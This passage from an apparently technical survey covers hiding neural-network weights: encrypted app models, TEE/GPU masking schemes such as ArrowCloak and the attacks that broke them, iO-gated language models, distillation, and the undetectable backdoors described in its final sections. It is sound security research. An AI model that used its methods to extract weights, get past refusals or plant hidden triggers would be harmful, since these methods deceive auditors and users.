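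Witness encryption is better suited to delaying a release. Tse, Vanjani and Vesely mention messages that open once a blockchain reaches a certain length, which works as a rough clock. A developer could publish a locked model this way and give defenders a year to prepare, without trusting anyone to keep the key. After that year, anyone could download it as an ordinary open-weight model.

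## 2019–2026: scrambled and partly hidden neural network weights

Obfuscation is not yet practical for AI models, so companies that put models on customers' devices hide the weights with methods that need less computation. Many encrypt the model only while it is in storage. Researchers have also tried rearranging the weights, masking them with secret numbers, and keeping a small part of the model in protected hardware. These methods are usually meant to stop competitors from copying a model, but one that really hid the weights would also stop an attacker from reaching the full model M inside the gated model.

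### Encrypted models in phone apps

Many phone apps contain small neural networks for tasks such as reading bank cards or checking that the camera sees a live person and not a photograph. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. In 602 of these (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could copy them from the installation file.

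The other apps encrypted their models but had to decrypt them before use, because a processor needs the true weights in memory while the model runs. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, but it is far too slow. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on a phone they controlled and searched its memory for the models with a widely used inspection tool. They recovered models from 66% of the apps they tried. Some suppliers had encrypted a model several times or encrypted the program as well, but the unencrypted model still ended up in memory.

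One extraction often exposed many apps, because app makers buy models from the same few suppliers. The 18 distinct models that Sun and colleagues extracted appeared in 347 apps. Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a more determined attacker would probably have done better. A stolen model also helps an attacker find inputs that fool it, a serious problem for apps that protect accounts with a face check.

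Running the whole model inside a TEE would keep the plain weights out of ordinary memory. But 54% of the apps used the phone's graphics chip for speed, and code inside a phone's TEE can't easily use that chip.

### Rearranging a network without changing it

A developer could instead leave the weights readable but scramble them. This is easy, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

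output = 3 × max(0, x + 2y) + 5 × max(0, 4x − y)

If x and y are both 1, each neuron gives 3 and the output is 9 + 15 = 24. Listing the neurons in the other order changes nothing. Nor does multiplying the weights that go into the first neuron by 10 and dividing the weight that comes out of it by 10. With both changes, the network becomes

output = 5 × max(0, 4x − y) + 0.3 × max(0, 10x + 20y)

which gives 15 + 9 = 24 again, and matches the original on every other input too. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries of the network. A layer of 768 neurons has more than 10¹⁸⁸⁴ possible orders, even before any rescaling.

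Scrambling by symmetry preserves a network's behaviour and adds no computation when it runs. It does almost nothing for safety, because the scrambled copy is still an ordinary network, and anyone who could fine-tune the refusals out of the original could do the same to the copy. If a developer reorders the neurons, the weight updates made during training are reordered in the same way, so fine-tuning works exactly as well as before. Rescaling changes the size of some updates, so an attacker might have to adjust the learning rate.

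Scrambling does make it harder to tell which public model a fine-tuned one came from, since comparing the weights number by number no longer works. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares what the layers do to the same inputs, and this worked in tests on 31 open models. One was Reflection-70B, which the company HyperWrite had presented as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 when it was really a version of Llama 3. The method covers only one common type of fine-tuning, but it shows that a model's origin can still be traced after scrambling.

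Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MIMOSANET*, tried to make a network that breaks when anyone changes it. They replaced a neuron with two weaker copies whose effects add up to the original. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 5 could become one copy at 0.001 of its strength with an outgoing weight of 4,001, and another at 0.999 of its strength with an outgoing weight of 1. Together these give 4.001 + 0.999 = 5. Changing the first copy's strength from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the total to about 9. They also added decoy neurons that cancel each other out until somebody alters their weights.

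They tested this on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. Random changes of 5% to the weights reduced the original network's accuracy by at most 0.2%. In the fragile version, changes of less than 1% reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits. Further training also ruined the fragile version unless it left the weights almost unchanged.

This comes closer than the other methods here to a model that nobody can adapt, but the test was weak. The simulated attackers trained the fragile network as it was or tried to imitate its inner layers, and none tried to merge the split neurons back together. Szentannai and colleagues argued that finding the decoys could take exponentially many steps. They based this on the number of combinations to search, as Chow and colleagues had done for their white-box tables, but a better method might not need the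 search. A thief could also distil a new network from the final answers, which the decoys don't affect.

### Splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU

Hiding the weights properly requires keeping something out of the attacker's reach. A TEE could do this, but it is too slow to run a whole model. Xiong, Sun and colleagues report in *LoRO* (2025) that running a model entirely inside a TEE took 112 times as long as running it without protection. Since most of the computation is multiplication by the weights, a split scheme sends the multiplications to an ordinary GPU and keeps the lighter steps in the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach, partly because GPUs with built-in protection are still hard to get.

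In a typical scheme, the TEE holds a matrix of weights, W, and gives the GPU a masked version, W′. The GPU multiplies the input X by W′ and returns the product, which the TEE converts into XW.

The obvious mask is a matrix R of random numbers. The GPU would receive only W + R, and the TEE would subtract XR from the GPU's result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that this saves the TEE no work, because calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW. With a 768 × 768 matrix, either one needs 589,824 multiplications for each row of X. A useful mask therefore needs some structure that lets the TEE remove it with less computation, and an attacker can look for that structure.

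*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a scheme from Microsoft, splits a model into two parts instead of masking its weights. A small part, which holds most of the valuable information, stays on a trusted computer such as a cloud server. The large remainder, which does most of the computation, goes to the user's device in plain form. The two machines exchange intermediate results as the model runs. The trusted computer hides its results with random noise, prepared in advance, so that the user can't work out the hidden weights from them.

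Random noise can guarantee that these messages are safe, but there is no comparable guarantee that the exposed remainder is useless to an attacker. Refael and colleagues call a split safe if an attacker who holds the remainder can build no better copy of the model than one who can only query the original. They hypothesize that language models can be split safely. In their experiments, fine-tuning the exposed part restored only some of the model's ability, and less when they exposed less of the model. An attacker with a better method or more data might restore more. SLIP also needs the trusted computer every time the model runs, so if that computer is the developer's server, the user depends on the developer much as an API customer does.

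*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, presents a newer scheme. It argues that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they return to the trusted execution environment (TEE) so often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Many of the fast schemes reordered and rescaled the columns of W. A column is a list of numbers, usually the weights that go into one neuron, and can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Game of Arrows* that five such schemes hid the columns' order and lengths but left their directions unchanged. For example, multiplying the column (3, 4) by 10 gives (30, 40), an arrow ten times as long that points the same way.

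Companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which usually changes the weights only slightly. Each arrow in the private model therefore points in almost the same direction as its counterpart in the public model. Unrelated arrows made of hundreds of numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the true counterpart is easy to identify. An attack called ArrowMatch used this similarity in direction to undo the reordering, then corrected the lengths with a small amount of data from querying the model.

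The same researchers proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns every arrow before releasing it. The TEE chooses a secret direction v by adding up random multiples of the model's own columns. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers chosen separately for each column. For the whole matrix,

W′ = (WD + vqᵀ)Π

where D holds the scales pᵢ, q is the list of multiples qᵢ, and Π shuffles the columns. In the matrix vqᵀ, every column is a multiple of v.

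The masks on all the columns share one direction, v, so the TEE can remove them with little computation. It calculates Xv once, then subtracts the right multiple of it from each column of the GPU's output. Against this defence, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who had never seen the masked weights.

### A hardness argument that ran backwards

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights from ArrowCloak amounted to solving learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind much lattice cryptography. If they were right, ArrowCloak's security would have been far better supported than that of its rivals. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found several faults in the argument.

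The proof's most basic fault was that it ran in the wrong direction. It had to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues had shown only that their own problem could be written as LWE equations, but so can easy problems. For example, if every error is zero, the equations can be solved with school algebra.

The arithmetic was also wrong. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the weights by a large constant and rounded them. If the constant is 100, 0.5 × 0.4 becomes 50 × 40 = 2,000, but the correct answer, 0.2, becomes 20. The two sides of the equation no longer match, and the published argument did not correct for this.

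LWE also requires random coefficients and independent errors, whereas in ArrowCloak both come from the same secret weights. Wang and colleagues had checked that the differences between the public and private weights, which served as the errors, followed a bell curve. Liu and colleagues found that this was true of every protected layer in BERT, but of few or none in several other models. They still put BERT's columns back in order perfectly.

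### Why a shared direction shows

Because a scheme with a faulty proof can still be secure, Liu and colleagues also looked for a weakness in ArrowCloak itself and found one in the shared direction v.

Take four secret columns, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let v be (1, 1). If the secret multiples are 20, −30, 50 and −10, the masked columns are

(21, 20), (−30, −29), (49, 50) and (−10, −11).

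Every arrow has turned, and no single arrow reveals its old direction, but together they lie almost exactly along one line, which reveals v. The mask adds the same amount to both numbers in a column, so the differences between them are still 1, −1, −1 and 1, as in the secret columns.

Hiding one dimension conceals half the information in a column of two numbers, but it leaves 767 dimensions exposed in a column of 768. Shuffling the columns does not disguise the fact that vqᵀ has rank one. Liu and colleagues estimated the secret direction to within 0.032 degrees in the three models where they measured it. They could then ignore that direction and compare the rest of each column with the public model, much as ArrowMatch had done.

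They tested six models, including two image generators, and matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns to their counterparts. They needed no queries to the private model and no training data, and the calculation for BERT took under 12 seconds. For the four models with a standard accuracy measure, the copies performed almost as well as the originals:

| Model and task | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
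|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, recognising objects in photos | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, judging sentiment | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining areas in medical images | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The natural fix is to mask the columns with several secret directions instead of one, which Liu and colleagues tried on BERT. The last column of the table compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the computation needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

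| Secret directions | Columns matched | Agreement with original | Extra TEE work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The sentiment test has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. The mask protects the model's abilities once it uses 512 directions, but the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so there is no reason to split the model.

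### The same weakness in other schemes

In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues showed that ArrowCloak's problem was general. They found that seven published schemes combined just four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a mask with only a few directions. Any combination of these leaves the original directions of the columns largely exposed.

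They attacked five of the schemes, and the most general combination of the four operations, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Copies made from the five schemes averaged about 90.5% accuracy, while an attacker with the plain weights would have reached 91.1% and one with only the public model and the same small amount of data would have reached 62.5%. One of the five was LoRO, whose designers had broken earlier schemes before proposing it in 2025. White-box cryptography had gone through the same cycle of breaks and repairs for two decades.

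Several of these schemes change their secret masks regularly. Chow and colleagues had recommended frequent replacement for white-box software, but here it can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights. Comparing the versions helps the attacker separate the weights from the masks. An attacker who owns the device can collect more versions by leaving it running.

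Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger mask that also mixes columns together and rows together. It ran about as fast as ArrowCloak and reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62.2%, roughly what an attacker could achieve without the masked weights. However, they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new mask, and they claim no formal guarantee. On one image model the attack reached 53%, well below the 68% that an attacker could get by ignoring the masked weights. This suggests that the attack was failing to undo the new mask, which is weaker evidence than showing that no attack could recover useful information from the masked weights.

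### When the secret model has no public relative

The attacks on ArrowCloak and its rivals assume that the attacker has the public model from which the secret one was fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for GPT-2 by replacing that public model with one of the same shape that someone else had trained separately. The attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83%, close to guessing.

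Some of the findings hold without a public model. The LWE argument is logically flawed whatever the attacker has. An attacker can also estimate the shared mask's direction from the masked weights alone. Zhou and colleagues likewise needed only several masked versions of the same weights to remove masks with few directions. The public model is needed to restore the columns' original order and lengths. Without it, the columns remain shuffled separately in every layer, and neither group showed how to reassemble them. This problem may be hard, or it may be unsolved only because few people have tried.

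The untested case, a secret model with no public ancestor, matters most for misuse. If a secret model has a public ancestor, anyone can already download most of its capabilities, and the mask hides only what fine-tuning added. A developer who trained a new and more dangerous model from scratch would have more to hide, and these attacks would not work on it in their current form. But that developer could never safely release an unmasked base model or a close variant, since attackers might use either as the reference they lack.

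Keeping the weights secret would also not be enough to preserve the refusals. Both groups assume that the device's owner studies what the GPU receives but runs its computations as instructed. An owner who disobeyed could return altered results to the TEE and perhaps change the model's behaviour without learning its weights. Slalom, a split system from 2019, checked the GPU's work to prevent tampering, and a scheme meant to preserve safeguards would have to do the same.

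Both groups also exclude attacks on the TEE itself. An attacker who extracted D, q, v and Π with a hardware attack like those of 2025 and 2026 could remove ArrowCloak's mask exactly, with or without a public model.

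## 2022–2026: what perfect obfuscation of a language model would protect

Even if a developer could obfuscate a whole language model as easily as compressing a file, users could still run the model and read its answers, and they could do a lot with those answers.

### What the seal would hide

Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation would hide the most, if anyone could achieve it for chat models. Someone holding the obfuscated model would learn only what they could learn from its replies.

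An attacker couldn't read a perfectly obfuscated model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates as it produces an answer. With an open-weight model, an attacker can study these to find what produces a refusal and suppress it. They also couldn't fine-tune the obfuscated model, since fine-tuning requires weights that they can read and adjust.

The developer could also hide the model's probabilities. A language model calculates how likely every possible next token is, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The full list gives a distiller much more information than the chosen token does. But a circuit has no randomness of its own. If the user supplies the random numbers, they can estimate the probabilities by running one prompt many times with different random numbers and counting the results. About 2,100 runs would measure a probability of 30% to within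 roughly one percentage point. The program could instead calculate its random numbers from the prompt and a secret key, but then the same prompt would always get the same reply.

### What the holder could still do

Sealing a model wouldn't remove its faults, and the holder could search in private, without a time limit, for prompts that get harmful answers. Suppose one in a million random variations of a forbidden request succeeds. A customer whom the company bans after 20 attempts has about a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding. Someone with a sealed copy that answers once a second can make a million attempts in under 12 days, which gives them a 63% chance. They could also rewind a conversation to any earlier point and try a different message.

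When somebody publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a company can block it on its own servers, but every downloaded, obfuscated copy will keep answering it. Black-box access, as the definition of VBB uses the term, is like access to a server with no logs, query limits or bans. A real AI service is much harder to misuse, so even perfect VBB obfuscation would not make a downloaded model as safe as an API.

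### Copying a sealed model through its answers

The holder could also distil the sealed model by training an ordinary model, which anyone can modify, on its outputs. How much of the sealed model's ability the new model gains depends heavily on the task.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.43%, so nearly all the benefit came from the written reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, solutions from the most effective of the three models raised the score from 1% to 16%, while final answers alone raised it to 11%.

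In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a newer student model with 4 billion parameters learned from the text of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It gained between 21 and 41 points on four sets of competition maths problems, but less than 2 points on tests of science, health and following instructions. A large gain in one area therefore doesn't have to bring large gains in others.

Student models seem to learn more when they can request help from a teacher model during training. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students could request help from a stronger model while training but took the final test alone. Training without this help lowered the score from 59.8 to 52.1. On a test of agent tasks, one student with 9 billion parameters came within 0.3 points of a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation, although the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters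 at each step.

Some methods don't change the student's weights. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a system that compares a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same tasks, then writes instructions for the student. On spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, these instructions closed 75–95% of the gap between the two. They can't supply an ability that the student lacks altogether, such as deeper calculation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) lists tasks on which at least one student did worse after distillation than before.

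These experiments don't show that anyone can copy all of a leading model, but companies behave as if partial copies are very valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). They wrote that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs.

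Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to prevent distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who tried to extract the private reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated ordinary interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database. The same approach could work on a sealed model that hid its reasoning.

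A company that runs its model on its own servers can act against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90–99%. The developer of an obfuscated model that users download would have no such defence. If 100 copies each took ten seconds to answer, they would produce 16 million exchanges in under three weeks, and the distiller would need no fraudulent accounts.

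A student model distilled from the gated model G is trained only on the answers G gives, so distillation doesn't directly reveal information that the full model M contains but the gate blocks. An attacker would have to extract that information from the sealed file.

### How iO could protect what the gate refuses

Nobody knows how to achieve VBB for a language model, so a developer would probably have to rely on iO. The argument below is derived from the definition of iO and is not a published theorem about language models.

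Suppose M can answer four questions, and the check H flags the third because its answer is dangerous. Let M₀ be a model that gives the same answers to the other three but has a blank in place of the dangerous one. If each model is placed behind the same gate, which refuses flagged questions, both programs refuse the third question and give the same answers to the rest. Once the gated program is obfuscated with iO, nobody can efficiently tell whether the developer started from M or M₀.

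The general argument takes four steps:

1. Let G₀ be the gated version of M₀, so G₀(x) = refuse if H(x) flags x, and otherwise G₀(x) = M₀(x).
2. If M₀(x) = M(x) for every input x that H lets through, G and G₀ behave identically. The developer pads G until the two are also the same size.
3. Suppose an attacker can extract the dangerous answer from iO(G) with probability p. Someone who already knows the answer could run this attack on an unlabelled file and see whether the answer comes out. By the definition of iO, this must not reveal which file they have, so the attack must also succeed on iO(G₀) with a probability very close to p.
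4. But G₀ never contained the answer. Anyone who gets it from iO(G₀) has in effect discovered it for themselves, so the sealed version of G gives them no real help.

The ignorant model only has to exist, and the developer needs some limit on its size to know how much padding to add. The argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to build that model, and removing one piece of knowledge from a trained network without disturbing anything else is very hard. A developer who did have M₀ could simply publish G₀, and would need obfuscation only to stop people from teaching it the missing answer.

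### Gaps in the gate

The argument requires H to catch every input that would produce the dangerous answer. If H misses one strange wording, x\*, then G and G₀ give different outputs on it and are not equivalent. The definition of iO then guarantees nothing about any information that M contains and M₀ doesn't, even on other subjects.

*On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) partly solves this problem by proving that iO still protects two programs that differ on only a few inputs, if those inputs are hard to find. "A few" here means a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

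If G and G₀ differ on a single input x\*, an attacker who can tell iO(G) from iO(G₀) can find x\* by binary search. The attacker puts all possible inputs in order and builds a hybrid program that behaves like G₀ on the first half and like G on the second. If x\* is in the first half, the hybrid is equivalent to G₀, and otherwise it is equivalent to G. The attacker can therefore find out which half contains x\*, then split that half and repeat. For a prompt of 48,000 bits, this takes 48,000 rounds. So if finding x\* is infeasible, telling iO(G) from iO(G₀) must be too.

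Real gaps in a language model's safeguards are unlikely to meet these conditions. If a 1,000-word prompt gets past the gate, and still works when the user swaps any of 200 words for a synonym, it has 2²⁰⁰ working versions, or about 10⁶⁰. People also regularly find such prompts. Boyle and colleagues left open what happens when two programs differ on many inputs.

Cryptographers had hoped for a stronger tool, differing-inputs obfuscation. It would hide the difference between two programs whenever nobody can find an input on which their outputs differ, even if many such inputs exist. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues, gave a strong reason to doubt that a fully general version exists.

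One construction uses two programs that check for a message with a valid digital signature. On a validly signed message, the first program returns 0 and the second returns 1. On any other input, both return 0. Nobody without the signing key can find an input on which they differ. But an attacker can tell the two obfuscated programs apart with an obfuscated helper program that contains the signing key. The helper takes any program as input, calculates a short hash of its code, signs the hash, runs the program on the hash and signature, and returns the resulting bit. For these two programs, that bit shows which one the attacker supplied. Each run reveals only one bit that depends on a fresh signature, so the attacker never seems to collect a complete signature.

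That last point is a conjecture, because it assumes that somebody can obfuscate the helper well enough to protect the signatures. An attacker is also unlikely to find such a convenient helper in practice. The result makes a general theorem implausible, but it doesn't prevent a developer from assuming that one particular sealed model is secure.

A gate could also check the model's answers, and so catch a dangerous one however the user had worded the question. *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico's proposal for the Machina iO project, outlines a similar idea. An AI model would run in encrypted form, and an obfuscated program would decrypt its answers only for permitted purposes. The owners of medical records could then let the records be used to design cancer drugs but not deadly viruses. Such a program would still have to recognise forbidden answers reliably, even if the user asked for them in code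 or in many small pieces.

### When permitted answers give the secret away

The ignorant model also has to exist, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose H flags the question "What is 17 × 23?" but M answers every other multiplication. A user can ask for 17 × 20 and 17 × 3, then add the answers, 340 and 51, to get 391. Every equivalent program gives these permitted answers, which are enough to work out the forbidden one, so no equivalent program is ignorant of it.

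Language models often resemble this example more than the table of four questions, because much of what makes them dangerous is general skill with many harmless uses. A model that can find and fix security flaws in software has most of the skill needed to exploit them. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open model only on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous ability between the open model and an unrestricted leading model. To lack that ability, M₀ would have to withhold some of the harmless answers too, so it would no longer match M.

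The argument works best for facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as a password or an arbitrary string of digits. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered training data to keep dangerous facts out of a model. A model trained that way can't serve as M₀, because it would word many harmless answers differently from M, and iO requires the two models to give identical outputs.

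### Locking every answer

A developer could lock all the answers and require permission for each one, which would avoid having to identify dangerous prompts. Cheng and colleagues turned their proposal for permission tokens into a formal framework, OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal). The user sends the owner a short code calculated from the prompt and, if the owner approves, gets a token that works only for that prompt. The protected model must answer almost as M would when given a valid token, and clearly worse without one.

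They define security with two games. In both, the attacker has the complete protected file and can obtain tokens for N prompts.

- **Model extraction.** The attacker produces a stand-alone model that needs no tokens. A referee then picks a new prompt at random, and the attacker wins if the copy's answer is close enough to M's.
- **Permission forgery.** The referee picks a new prompt at random, and the attacker tries to produce a token for it. The attacker wins if the protected model accepts the token and answers almost as M would.

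The extraction game is a reasonable test for a business but a weak one for safety. If some public model matches M on 60% of ordinary prompts, an attacker can submit that model and win 60% of the time without using the protected file. A copy that reproduced only M's most dangerous knowledge would nearly always lose, because random prompts would rarely concern it.

The first of the three theorems concerns unlimited attackers, who can always rebuild the model from its answers. The second is that iO is enough to build a secure OML scheme if nobody can forge the signatures that serve as tokens. The owner obfuscates a program that checks the signature on the prompt, runs M if the signature is valid and returns noise otherwise. Anyone who made the program accept a new prompt without permission would have forged a signature, so this part of the proof is sound.

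Cheng and colleagues' proof that the model can't be extracted has a gap. They compare the program with an equivalent one in which the check and the model are thoroughly entangled. They argue that any attack that removed the check from the first would also work on the second, where removing it is supposed to be impossible. But iO guarantees only that the two programs are equally hard to attack, so both could be easy to attack. The proof assumes that an entangled version exists from which nobody can extract the model, which is most of what it needed to show.

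The argument about ignorant models doesn't fill this gap. The natural ignorant program here always returns noise. It differs from the real one on every prompt with a valid signature, and there are far too many of those for the theorem of Boyle and colleagues to apply. Differing-inputs obfuscation would protect against an attacker with no tokens, but Garg and colleagues built their counterexample from programs with this kind of signature check. An attacker who had bought even one token could use it to tell the two programs apart.

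### How many answers are too many

The third theorem limits how many tokens the owner can safely issue. An attacker who collects

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

permitted answers can, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a copy whose average squared error is at most ε. The outputs are on a scale from 0 to 1. The number d, called the pseudo-dimension, measures how many different patterns of behaviour a family of models can produce, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

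If C is 1, δ is 1% and ε is 0.1, the attacker needs about 100 million answers for a small family with a d of one million. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises this to 10 billion. If d is 100 billion, a rough figure for a language model with that many parameters, the attacker needs 10 trillion answers at an ε of 0.1. This is about 600,000 times the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported.

The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough for an attacker to copy the model, but fewer might also be enough, so it doesn't show that selling one trillion answers is safe. Real distillers may need fewer because they start with a capable student and want only some of the teacher's abilities, whereas the theorem covers an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the model. However, the theorem also assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting copy, which may take an impossible amount of computing.

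Tokens also force a choice between privacy and safety. If the code the user sends hides the prompt, the owner can count requests and charge for them but can't tell whether one is dangerous. If the owner can read the prompt, a hospital that wanted to keep its data on its own computers loses much of the benefit of running the model there. Either way, the model stops working when the owner stops issuing tokens.

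### Fingerprints as a fallback

Cheng and colleagues don't expect iO to be practical soon, so they also built a system that detects unauthorised use after the fact. Before releasing the weights in ordinary form, the owner fine-tunes the model to give secret replies to secret prompts, called fingerprints. Companies that want to offer the model to the public sign a licence, pay a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors send fingerprint prompts to public services. If a service gives the secret reply and has no record of permission for that prompt, the company loses its deposit.

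If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, n independent fingerprints catch it with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With 100 fingerprints, the chance of catching a company is 99.4% if it hides 5% of its queries and 63% if it hides 1%. In tests, Cheng and colleagues could add around 1,000 fingerprints to a model of about 7 billion parameters with little loss of accuracy. Roughly half or more of the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning.

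This could work well against businesses with something to lose. But an inspector can't prompt a model that someone runs at home, and a fingerprint doesn't stop a model from giving a harmful answer. The OML paper has twelve authors, six of whom list the Sentient Foundation as an affiliation. The system it proposes needs a platform that issues permissions and holds deposits, so these six may have a commercial interest in its adoption.

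### Backdoors that auditors can't find

A fingerprint is a secret input that makes a model do something its users don't expect. A dishonest developer could use the same idea to plant a backdoor, which lets anyone who knows the secret control the model's output.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company could build in a check for a digital signature hidden in unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. If the signature matches the rest of the application, the model approves the loan. The company could then sell signatures to applicants. Someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained model.

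An auditor with the model's code might notice a signature check, but Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that a full inspection would not reveal. These backdoors work for a few simple kinds of network that start from random numbers. The company follows the agreed training method exactly, on the agreed data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. For one of these backdoors, finding the pattern would require solving a continuous version of LWE.

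Obfuscation would extend this to any neural network. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, convert a network into a circuit, obfuscate it with iO and convert it back. They hide the backdoor with a function like Stretch, which expanded short strings in the public-key example:

1. Take a clean model and add a backdoor that opens only if the input contains a string s for which Stretch(s) equals a stored value. Choose the stored value truly at random. Almost certainly no s produces it, so the backdoor can never open. The model behaves as before, and iO hides the addition.
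2. Replace the stored value with Stretch(s\*), where the developer knows s\*. Nobody can efficiently tell this value from a random one, so nobody can detect this change either.

The backdoor now works, and an auditor with the whole file can't distinguish it from the clean model. Kalavasis and colleagues also require a signature, so that someone who sees one triggering input can't make others. For language models, they hide the trigger in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt, which the backdoor can pass to a different, malicious model. All this assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, because otherwise obfuscation would be a warning sign.

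In the argument for the gated model, iO hides knowledge that no input can bring out, whereas here it hides a secret input that could bring out anything. A developer could therefore publish a sealed model that refuses all dangerous requests except those signed with the developer's key, and no outside inspector could rule out such an exception.

iO could also conceal a model's poor quality. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, assumed iO and a special type of digital signature. They showed how a dishonest developer could make a model that is right on all its training examples and no better than a coin toss on everything else, yet which nobody can efficiently tell from a perfect model. Their auditor has no new examples to test, and an auditor who had some would discover the fraud at once. The threat is therefore most serious where new data are expensive, as in medical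 trials.

### What auditors and users could do instead

A user may not need to find a hidden backdoor if they can tell when somebody is using it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a way of drawing random inputs.
2. A referee draws a random trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function f\* that differs from f on x\* but on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
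4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing x\* could make the honest and backdoored cases look identical.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win by learning from random examples of the function's outputs to predict its output for the input in question, then comparing the prediction with the real output. Backdoored outputs are too rare to affect the examples much. The defender's chance of a mistake is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, the yes-or-no version of the pseudo-dimension. If that dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million, the chance is around one in 10,000, ignoring a constant factor.

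With realistic computing power, this defence works for any efficiently learnable family of functions. But Christiano and colleagues use iO and punctured keys to prove that no efficient defence works for general circuits. Nobody has an efficient learning method with the necessary guarantees for large language models, so a user of a sealed model couldn't rely on this defence.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several other responses, including having the developer prove that they ran an agreed training method correctly. The random numbers used in training would have to come from the client or from several independent parties, because some backdoors are hidden entirely in those numbers. Producing the proof would take much more work than the training itself. The approach suits clients who only rent computing power, but not those who rely on the developer's expertise, because they have no agreed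 method to check against.

Clients might also hope to damage a backdoor by training the model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature-based backdoors can survive this, and a client with a sealed model couldn't do the extra training anyway.

Adding random noise to each input is more promising, because it requires no access to the weights. If the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, it usually destroys the trigger. But a developer who expects noise can design a trigger that survives it, and noise strong enough to be safe may ruin the model's ordinary answers. For a language model, the closest equivalent might be having another model paraphrase every prompt, which could destroy a trigger hidden in the wording. Kalavasis and colleagues write that attackers could adapt their backdoors to the defences proposed so far.

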